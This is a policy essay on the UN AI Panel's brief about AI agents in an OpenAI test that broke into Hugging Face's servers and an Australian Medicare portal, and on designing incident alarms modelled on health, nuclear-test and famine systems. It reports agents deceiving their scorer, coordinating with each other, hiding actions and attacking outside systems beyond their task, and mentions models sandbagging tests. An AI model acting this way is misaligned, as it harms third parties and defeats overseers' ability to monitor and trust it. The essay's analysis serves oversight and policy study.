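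Knowing why the agents cheated helps prevent a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that try to fool the scorer. The extra weeks of investigation were therefore valuable. But a government deciding whether to ask its own AI companies about their tests didn't need to know the agents' motive. The Panel could have published two pages in July stating what both companies had confirmed, then explained the causes in September. Its mandate for thematic briefs doesn't prevent this.

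### How far AI moved in the meantime

A delay of 132 days means more in AI than in most fields. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the time horizon of AI models (the length of task they complete half the time) was doubling about every 3.6 months. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days:

growth during a delay = 2^(days ÷ 110)

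| Period | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 365 | About 10-fold |
| First message to brief | 132 | About 2.3-fold |
| First message to disclosure | 70 | About 1.6-fold |
| Disclosure to brief | 62 | About 1.5-fold |
| Fuller account to brief | 26 | About 1.2-fold |

If the best model could do ten-hour tasks when the first agent left its note, the best model on the day of the brief could do tasks that take about 23 hours.

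The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put the growth over 132 days between 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold. The horizons are much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

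Older estimates give slower growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update to its method, put the doubling time in its original data from 2019 to 2025 at around seven months and warned that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The UN Panel used a range of four to seven months in July, which implies growth of 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold over 132 days.

A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reported figures for their own internal work.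 At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than one would expect from such charts.

This is a good reason not to use the time horizon to measure how much ordinary research an AI system can do. It is a weaker objection here, because an attempt to break into a computer system is unusually easy to check by seeing whether the command runs.

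The calculation also leaves out what people did during the delay. After the breach, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, paused part of the training of its upcoming models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. A model with a 50% longer time horizon may well be less dangerous than its predecessor if someone is monitoring it. But a company that hadn't yet understood the incident would have been testing stronger models behind the same weak barriers.

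Not every finding goes out of date as fast as models improve. A finding that AI agents can't yet do something may be wrong within months, but the finding that we don't know how to guarantee that agents obey becomes more important as they improve. The Panel's brief consisted mostly of findings of the second kind, so it was still largely true in September. Governments lost the chance to act on it earlier, but how much that mattered depends on whether they would have acted at all.

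### What the Panel concluded and what it left open

The Panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and wider research on AI agents. It found that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it is doing. It also described how training can teach a model to cheat when a company rewards it for passing tests that it can pass by cheating.

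In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel gave two readings of the breach. The "immediate lesson" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio said that researchers had long expected people to be at risk of losing control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers didn't want, was able to pursue that goal, and ran somewhere that gave it the chance. All three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory. (OpenAI was running an experiment at the time, but Hugging Face's servers were real.)

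The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty isn't evidence that people will stay in control. Both statements are correct, but a government can't use them to set a threshold for action. The Panel's members could at least have estimated the chance of a similar break-in within a year, which is much easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

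The Panel also made no recommendations, as its mandate requires. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, and left decision-makers to choose. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. An example emerged three days after the brief, with the news that another OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June. Nothing in the Panel's summary suggests that its members had known about it.

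The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones listed. The UN uses this label for texts it releases before its editors have finished with them. The label covers only wording and layout, so it doesn't indicate whether other scientists have checked the findings. The press release also shows signs of haste, including a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, in which nearly the same sentence appears twice.

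Neither the press release nor the web page mentions outside scientific review. The UN doesn't review the Panel's findings, which protects the members from political pressure but also means nobody at the UN would have caught a scientific error. Releasing a draft quickly and correcting it in public is a sensible way to issue a warning. It would be even better if the Panel marked which findings it considered settled and which it might revise.

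### The October objections

On 6 October, three of the five researchers who had criticised the Panel's July report responded to the brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a company's failure as unexplained machine behaviour.

They first argue that the Panel, by making this breach the subject of its first brief, presumed that AI agents are a new kind of danger, when the cause may have been a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The Panel's press release partly answers this, since it puts the neglect of basic cybersecurity first. The case was also a good practical choice, because few AI incidents have come with detailed accounts from both the developer and the victim, plus an outside investigation.

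But the best-documented incident may not be typical. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible to be unusually persistent, and then gave many of its agents impossible tasks. A reader of the brief would want to know how often agents carry out such attacks under ordinary conditions. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT could make them over 100 times rarer in the same test.

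Tucker and colleagues themselves note that similar failures have occurred at other leading AI companies, and that competitors were quick to publicise theirs. They regard this as hype. It could be, but the Panel's choice of subject looks better if several companies have the same problem.

Their second complaint is about humanlike language. The Panel states in the brief that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues are right that this goes beyond shorthand. The Panel could have described only the observable behaviour, which is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks after other agents had asked them to.

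They go too far when they treat the agents' written reasoning as merely plausible text. That reasoning can help predict what an agent will do next, whether or not the agent has intentions. The agents wrote that the scorer would check their methods, and then spent days on ways to deceive it. If OpenAI's estimate about its monitoring is even roughly right, somebody reading that reasoning could have stopped the attack.

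The most important objection, made by Tucker and colleagues, is that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to sentences such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the internal service that the agents overloaded) because such wording blames the model instead of the company.

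The chronology strongly supports them. People at OpenAI saw the early signs but didn't pass them on, let the test continue after an alert, restarted it after a second one, and hadn't turned on monitoring they already owned. A company that handled an ordinary computer virus this way would get little sympathy if it blamed the virus's misalignment.

Yet the Panel's text is less one-sided than the critics suggest. The same disclaimer about shorthand attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel also writes that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, so it describes a layered approach to managing the risk, though it makes no recommendations. The critics' explanation, that the training rewarded something other than what the developer wanted, is close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment.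 Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a commentary for a European think tank, calls the incident a textbook case of misalignment but still places the main risk in the freedom of action that people gave the model.

The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If poor security was the whole problem, OpenAI could fix it with better barriers and stricter managers. But if training also produces agents that look for ways around barriers, those barriers may fail against the next model. OpenAI's records support the second concern, because attempts at this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

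Tucker and colleagues prefer legal liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling the dispute about catastrophe. The Panel also discusses liability, but points to the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. It could have noted that these difficulties, though real for a catastrophe, are much smaller for this breach, where OpenAI has admitted what its models did and to whom. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, but it doesn't give anyone else warning of a danger.

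Ahmed's article about the Panel's donors and the funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, published four days after the brief, had further damaged trust in the Panel by then. The Panel is unlikely to have been trying to protect OpenAI, since the brief opens with the company's neglect of basic cybersecurity, though a suspicious reader might link those ties to the brief's greater focus on the model than on the company.

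### A warning or an analysis?

The brief appeared 72 days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it was an analysis after the fact for that breach. It was also a weak warning about later and worse incidents, because it named a harm and explained how it could come about without specifying a probability, a time period or who should prepare.

OpenAI had issued a more usable warning 26 days earlier, one that a bank's security staff could act on. It called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went further in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, calling the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

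By 21 September, the warning was no longer new. The Panel added the backing of a source that doesn't sell AI models, linked the breach to wider research, and argued that such failures cross borders. These additions are useful to the General Assembly, where a blog post by OpenAI would carry less weight. They are the strengths of an assessment rather than an alarm, but the Panel delivered them unusually fast.

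Experts had foreseen this type of failure. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio named a key emerging risk at a public session on the Safety Report on 20 February: agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with each other. His description closely matches the breach, in which agents entered Hugging Face's servers 141 days later. Months before the session, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) had proposed concentrating on where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what they permit it to do, all of which OpenAI got wrong.

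The UN Panel also came close. According to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026), the Panel's 1 July report stated that nothing guarantees that agents will follow instructions and that evidence of violations was accumulating. The report came ten days before the break-in, but seven weeks after the first message inside OpenAI, which the Panel could not have known about.

Nobody seems to have foreseen the scale of the breach. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes it as the first known case in which an AI system chose and attacked a target on its own, outside its developer's intentions. In February, the Safety Report had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which would have reassured anyone deciding how closely to monitor a routine test.

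The general forecasts were right, but they reached ministers and readers of long reports. The people who could have prevented the breach were the on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June. They needed to know that agents passing notes to each other was a reason to stop this particular test, and no international panel had told them.

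## Alarm systems in health, nuclear testing and famine

Governments and aid agencies already run international alarm systems for disease outbreaks, nuclear tests and famines. These systems can respond without waiting for a long report. Each has a regular supply of evidence, a rule for what counts as an emergency or a violation, and someone who decides whether the rule applies.

| System | Input | Rule | Who decides |
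|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Reports from governments, plus news and other unofficial sources | An extraordinary event that could spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response | The Director-General of the World Health Organization |
| Test-ban treaty's monitoring network | Sensors for tremors, sound waves and radioactivity | No nuclear explosions | Each member state, for itself |
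| Famine classification | Surveys of hunger, malnutrition and deaths | Three fixed thresholds | Analysts by consensus, with a review committee |

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 197 countries. When a government finds an unusual outbreak on its territory, it must assess it against standard criteria. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

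The 24-hour notification deadline starts once officials have assessed the event, which may be long after the first patient falls ill. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* also requires the health ministry to sign off the notification. A government that spends a week on its assessment can still meet the deadline, even though its notification is late. New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents has a similar weakness.

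WHO can follow up news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for governments. When it asks a country about a report, the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the country turns down WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

WHO staff scan 60,000 pieces of information in an average month, pick out 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events, according to slides from WHO (2023). WHO received reports of 4,861 events between 2007 and 2022 and declared seven emergencies, about one for every 700. Nobody treats the rest as false alarms. A notification doesn't commit anyone to declaring an emergency, and WHO generally keeps it from other countries until there is a good reason to share it. This makes it easier for a government to report a doubtful case.

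Only the Director-General can declare an emergency. He has to consult the affected country and normally takes advice from a committee of outside experts. The country has no veto, and if it still disagrees with him after 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead.

The committee was split when it met on 22 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in Wuhan, and again the next day. WHO (2020) reported that China had by then confirmed 557 cases, including 17 deaths, and that the virus was passing between people. Several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The Director-General could have declared one anyway but did not.

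WHO's Director-General declared the novel coronavirus outbreak an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, after the emergency committee met again and agreed. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) lists 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 across 18 other countries. China's confirmed cases had risen nearly 14-fold in a week, though some of the rise probably came from wider testing.

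Although a week was lost, the committee's complaint about the binary choice was fair. An expert who thought the outbreak was 40% likely to become a global emergency had to answer yes or no, and either answer would have misled people. At both meetings, the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

Governments have since amended the Regulations without adding that level. They rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. The amendments, in force since 19 September 2025, instead added a category above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. This looks like the wrong choice for early warning, because a higher category is mostly useful once an outbreak is already serious. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, seven of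 them because their parliaments had to approve first.

The Director-General acted much faster in 2026. On 17 May he declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he cited 246 suspected cases and eight positive results among the first 13 samples, and acknowledged that the true size of the outbreak was very uncertain.

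The Director-General declared the emergency before convening the committee, which WHO (2026) noted three days later that no Director-General had ever done until then. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. By 20 May, laboratories had confirmed 51 cases in Congo alone. Ebola kills a much larger share of patients than the coronavirus did, and this species of the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, so it made sense to act on fewer cases. But the quick decision could not make up for the time the virus had spread undetected.

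### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because several countries, including the United States, China and North Korea, haven't ratified it, but its monitoring network is already operating. The network is designed to have 337 facilities, according to Scoop's *CTBTO on the unusual seismic event detected in DRPK*. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, gives member states both the network's data and its own analyses.

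At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations picked up a large tremor at North Korea's test site. The technical findings in CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) give this sequence:

- Immediately: Member states get the raw data.
- After about one hour: They get the first automatic analysis.
- After four and six hours: They get more refined automatic results.
- 5 September: Human analysts issue a bulletin that draws on 131 seismic stations, narrows the location to an area of 109 square kilometres and describes the event as consistent with a man-made explosion.
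- 27 April 2018: The CTBTO confirms that its stations never detected any radioactivity from the test.

The last entry matters because the CTBTO can classify an explosion as nuclear only if it finds radioactivity. In a statement on the day of the test, its head, Lassina Zerbo, still used the phrase "If confirmed as a nuclear test" (CTBTO, 2017). The CTBTO never found radioactivity from that test, whereas it had done so about 55 days after the 2013 test.

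Governments didn't wait for complete proof of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test. North Korea had announced the test itself, and a senior UN official addressed the Security Council about it the next day. The CTBTO's monitoring network doesn't depend on such announcements. In 2013, the CTBTO gave its members data before North Korea said anything. If the rules had required complete proof, nobody could have raised an alarm in 2017.

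The CTBTO leaves it to member states to decide whether an explosion was nuclear. This spares it political fights over individual events, and a government that distrusts the official analysis can redo it from the raw data. But it also means nobody has to reach a conclusion, and a country with few seismologists must rely on the CTBTO's analysis or an ally's. Because the network detects tests only after they happen, it functions as a very fast observatory.

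### Famine

Aid agencies and governments classify hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (no relation to the IPCC). It has five phases, of which famine is the worst. The thresholds for a famine, as set out by FEWS NET (2024), a forecasting network that the United States set up, are:

- at least 20% of people in the area face an extreme lack of food,
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and
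- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day. If analysts lack some of the data but the rest points to famine, they can use the label "Famine Likely".

Analysts in each country try to agree on the classification and can ask for outside help if they can't. On 17 November 2020, South Sudan's analysts requested a review because they couldn't agree on how many people in six counties were in the worst phase (IPC, 2020). Two days later, the reviewers started the formal famine process, which brings in a committee of independent experts. AI panels have no such procedure for when their members can't agree.

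The 2011 famine in Somalia shows that an alarm can come late even after a good forecast. In August 2010, FEWS NET predicted poor rains, as the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) recounts. By December, a regional task force was telling donors and aid agencies to prepare at once, according to ENN, a nutrition charity. FEWS NET issued a specific famine warning in March 2011 and later described the episode in *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared famine in two regions, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle, on 20 July 2011, according to its political office for Somalia (UNPOS, 2011).

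Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the crisis caused 258,000 excess deaths (range 244,000 to 273,000) between October 2010 and April 2012. Other estimates of the normal death rate, which they trusted less, gave totals as low as 143,000. On their preferred estimate, there were more than 20,000 excess deaths a month from May to October 2011, so over 40,000 occurred in May and June, before the UN had declared a famine anywhere. Deaths had started rising in October 2010.

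The delay was partly due to how famine is defined. An area can't meet the famine thresholds until people are dying in large numbers, so a declaration confirms a disaster that has already started. The Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) notes that households can be in the catastrophe phase while malnutrition or deaths in their area have not yet reached the famine level.

Measurement adds more delay. The Somali surveys asked households about deaths over the previous three months, so the results lagged when deaths were rising. Among farming and herding households in the Bay region, the July survey found 1.10 deaths per 10,000 people a day, well under the threshold, although people there already needed food. The August survey found 2.17, just over the threshold.

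Aid agencies could have acted on the forecasts before the declaration. But Bailey writes in *Managing Famine Risk*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, that the aid system mobilised only after July. Fighting and restrictions on aid groups also kept help from many of the people who needed it, so an earlier declaration wouldn't have saved everyone. Still, Philippe Lazzarini, who coordinated UN aid in Somalia, told UN News (2013) that more could have been done before the declaration.

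Fixed thresholds make a famine harder to deny. Bailey reports that in 2005 the president of Niger refused to acknowledge a food crisis, saying his people "look well fed". It's difficult to say that about a district where a survey has found 30% of small children acutely malnourished. But one set of numbers may not suit every place. According to Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses*, researchers writing in The Lancet argue that experts designed the death threshold for rural Africa, and that mass starvation in middle-income cities can go unclassified for a long time.

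### Thresholds for AI

AI has no measure as widely agreed as a child's weight and height on which to base an alert threshold. If governments declared an alert when a model's estimated time horizon reached 24 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours, because the estimates can be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert could come up to four months too early or too late. Models that recognise tests, and could deliberately do badly on them, would make it even less reliable.

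AI companies have already written thresholds for their own models. But METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, which shows that a written threshold does little to settle such questions unless someone independent applies it.

A threshold based on events would probably work better. For example, an alert could follow whenever an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems without a person's direction. This rule is much easier to agree on than a capability score. The Medicare breach would have met this threshold in June 2026 and the Hugging Face breach in July, provided somebody had noticed. Both were serious enough to justify attention but did little lasting damage, so governments would still have had time to prepare for something worse.

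Basing the threshold on deaths or on billions of dollars in damage would repeat the mistake of the famine system, because the alarm would be credible but would come too late. A low threshold would bring more false alarms, but a scale with several levels would make them less disruptive. The lowest level might involve only asking companies to check their own records for similar behaviour.

AI also lacks a settled definition of an emergency. The Safety Report and the UN Panel define loss of control differently, and an alarm system would have to choose one definition or avoid the term. WHO's definition of an emergency is a useful model because it doesn't require experts to agree on what caused the event. Under similar criteria, an "extraordinary" AI incident that endangers other countries and may need a joint response could qualify whether the cause was misalignment, bad security or both. The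 definition is vague, but that matters less if one person has clear authority to apply it.

### A duty to notify

The health system puts the duty to notify on governments, which usually have hospitals and laboratories that can detect an outbreak. With AI, the developer often knows about an incident first, and the government may not know at all. A treaty that copied the Regulations would require the United States to report incidents at American companies, but it couldn't report incidents it didn't know about, so the companies would also need a duty to report.

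The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how much such a duty would help. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of its security staff recording it, Australia would have learned of it roughly four weeks earlier. That would still have been eight weeks after the break-in, because OpenAI could not have reported the breach before finding it.

WHO's right to follow up unofficial reports could be just as valuable. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, an international body with that right could have asked every leading developer whether its models were involved, and required a first answer within a day. A direct question might have led OpenAI to connect its own tests to the attack sooner.

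Companies would worry about their secrets and reputations. If a company had to announce every suspicious log entry publicly, it would probably look less hard for such entries. WHO keeps most notifications confidential at first, which is a sensible approach as long as the rules state when confidentiality ends.

### Sensors that a company can't switch off

North Korea could not stop its nuclear tests from shaking the ground in other countries. Most of what AI agents do leaves no comparable trace outside the company that runs them. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the agents inside are exchanging messages. The developer can keep the best records of what its agents do, but it can also choose not to collect them. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

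The closest equivalent to a distant seismic station is probably the victim's own records, which a developer can't switch off. Hugging Face noticed the attack by itself. If hosting companies, banks and government agencies shared such records with an international body, it might spot the same agents attacking several of them. But Australia seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI's email arrived, and victims' records can't reveal an agent that never leaves the developer's network.

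Evaluators inside the companies could cover that gap, but the companies can currently end their access, whereas North Korea can't shut down the seismic stations that detect its nuclear tests. A law guaranteeing the evaluators' access would fix part of the problem.

The CTBTO's practice of giving governments the data and leaving the conclusions to them is also hard to copy for AI. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, governments have received the conclusions without much of the evidence. Companies could share some AI data more freely, such as the addresses an agent attacked and the times of the attacks, because these reveal little about how a company builds its models.

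*Signals in the Noise*, which proposes an international body to watch for loss of control, is the published AI plan closest to the test-ban system, because it calls for continuous monitoring and raises concerns about combining monitoring with response. The five designs for an AI panel drew mainly on the climate panel instead.

### One person who can decide

Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report's text, but the report's rules don't give him the authority to declare an emergency. Nobody on the UN Panel has that authority either. An alarm system for AI modelled on WHO's would let one designated person issue an alert without first getting 40 experts to agree.

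Giving a named person the power to act isn't enough. In January 2020 the Director-General had that power but followed a divided committee. In May 2026 he acted first, and the committee reviewed his decision two days later. That order seems better suited to AI, because experts still guard against false alarms but nobody has to wait for their review.

A single decision-maker is also easier to pressure. WHO needed China's cooperation in 2020, and in its statement of 30 January it reported the committee's view that people should see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". A decision-maker who depended on OpenAI or Anthropic for information would have a similar reason to be polite. A legal right to the information would help, as would a fixed term that no government or company could cut short.

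It is less clear who should have the job. A co-chair of the UN Panel would be an awkward choice, given Bengio's existing influence and the American government's hostility to the Panel. The head of a technical body, such as the network of national AI institutes, might meet less resistance, although China was not among that network's founders. The person chosen would need staff on duty every day and a committee ready to meet within 48 hours. An alert would end if the committee disagreed with it. That would be embarrassing, but companies would have lost only a couple of days if the alert had been limited to requests to check their records and pause a few risky tests.

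## What governments do with the findings

On 1 July 2026 the UN Panel reported that nothing in current science guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. Governments heard this again in Geneva five days later and at the Security Council in September. By early December some of them had agreed on a communication channel and a voluntary pledge, but there was no international rule on AI agents.

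### What a panel may say

The UN Panel must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. This rule clearly allows the finding about agents, which describes the state of the science and leaves the response to governments. It would exclude recommendations like those Bengio made in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he said that "Frontier AI should be licensed like other critical technologies" and that developers should have to carry liability insurance.

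A panel can still say a lot without giving advice. It could say that developers' own tests will not be enough if governments want to find dangerous behaviour before release, since a government is free to reject that goal. Some of the UN Panel's claims come closer to advice. Calling one change the most urgent, for example, is nearly the same as recommending it. According to the UN's transcript of the July launch, Ressa said the report's "strongest directional claim" was that the most urgent change in governance is to move from moderating individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that manipulate people.

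At the launch, Bengio defended the rule by distinguishing truth from preferences, such as values and wishes. He said that mixing the two distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The UN therefore assigned the science to the Panel and the policy to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

That division is less clear in practice. News reports of the Security Council meeting identified Bengio as the Panel's co-chair, and he did not say in his speech that the call for licensing was his own. He is entitled to argue for licensing, but a delegate could easily have mistaken this for a recommendation from the Panel.

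### One hour in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel an hour on the first morning to present its report. Ministers and other speakers then had three hours for general statements, followed by thematic sessions.

The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

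The statements show how far apart governments were. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found that Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights in their statements, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Governments also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology, which the scholars thought could lead to real commitments.

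The Dialogue's only formal product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI is promising for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
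- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone.

The list does not include loss of control of AI agents or the prohibitions that civil society groups had requested. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says the groups' requests included bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens chemical or biological threats.

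Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had told the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that Geneva should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the signing of the UN Charter there in 1945. The meeting produced nothing comparable, but the UN General Assembly's resolution provides only for discussion and a summary, not for decisions. The Panel's report probably achieved as much as an hour-long presentation can. At a seminar held later in July by Brookings, an American think tank, some participants thought the report had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and security.

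The second Dialogue has a harder task. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and will draw on the Panel's next annual report. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which can begin in September 2027 at the earliest. At best, governments will have a non-binding list of priorities ten months after the Panel's first report.

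### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to call a meeting of ministers on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at the meeting.

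The company heads asked for more international mechanisms than most of the governments did. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

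Governments disagreed about who should make the rules. Shang and Tan (2026) summarise the positions in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua on a Security Council discussion of AI. France wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Britain stressed transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

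The meeting was a briefing and does not seem to have produced a resolution. The Panel is unlikely to have prompted it, because foreign ministers rarely arrange such a meeting at two days' notice and the breach had been public since July. The Panel was probably more useful for its independence. Bengio told the Council that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. Altman could not have made that point convincingly about his own models.

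The United States and China made a firmer decision that week. After a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that, at meetings in New York before the summit, economic officials had discussed giving each other early warnings of potential threats. There is no sign that the officials got the idea from either panel.

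### Citation and influence

Officials cite the two panels fairly often, but that is weak evidence of influence, because a government that has already decided what to do will look for an authoritative report to quote. A panel has influence only if the government would otherwise have acted differently or later.

The best-documented link between the Safety Report and a law is in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts, quoted the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said the law built on the experts' recommendations. The Safety Report may have helped Newsom justify signing SB 53, but legislators already wanted an AI safety law. They had passed a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed, in August 2024, five months before the first full Safety Report.

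Other evidence is vaguer. Participants at the Brookings seminar said that international forums were converging on the same AI risks, and partly credited both panels' reports. These remarks were anonymous, and they came from people who follow AI policy closely and so are much more likely than a typical minister to have read the reports. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. But ChatGPT came out between the two debates, and AI agents broke into other organisations' systems shortly before the second, so AI would have come up in many of the 2026 speeches without any panel.

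Clear cases of a government changing its policy because of either report are hard to find. This doesn't prove there are none, since officials seldom record what changed their minds, and the UN Panel has existed for less than a year. A minister quoting a finding is not enough to show that it affected policy.

### Why the United States refuses

The United States had voted against the Panel's membership in February, and Kratsios has stated its wider objection several times. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In September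 2026 he told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The refusal has political and commercial reasons. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces it to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology, because American choices would become the standard without a treaty if most of the world ran on American models.

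The worry about Chinese influence is more reasonable for a body with real powers than for a panel that can only publish. The American government also accepts some cooperation, as its channel with China shows. It seems willing to exchange information with a rival as long as no third party can tell it what to do.

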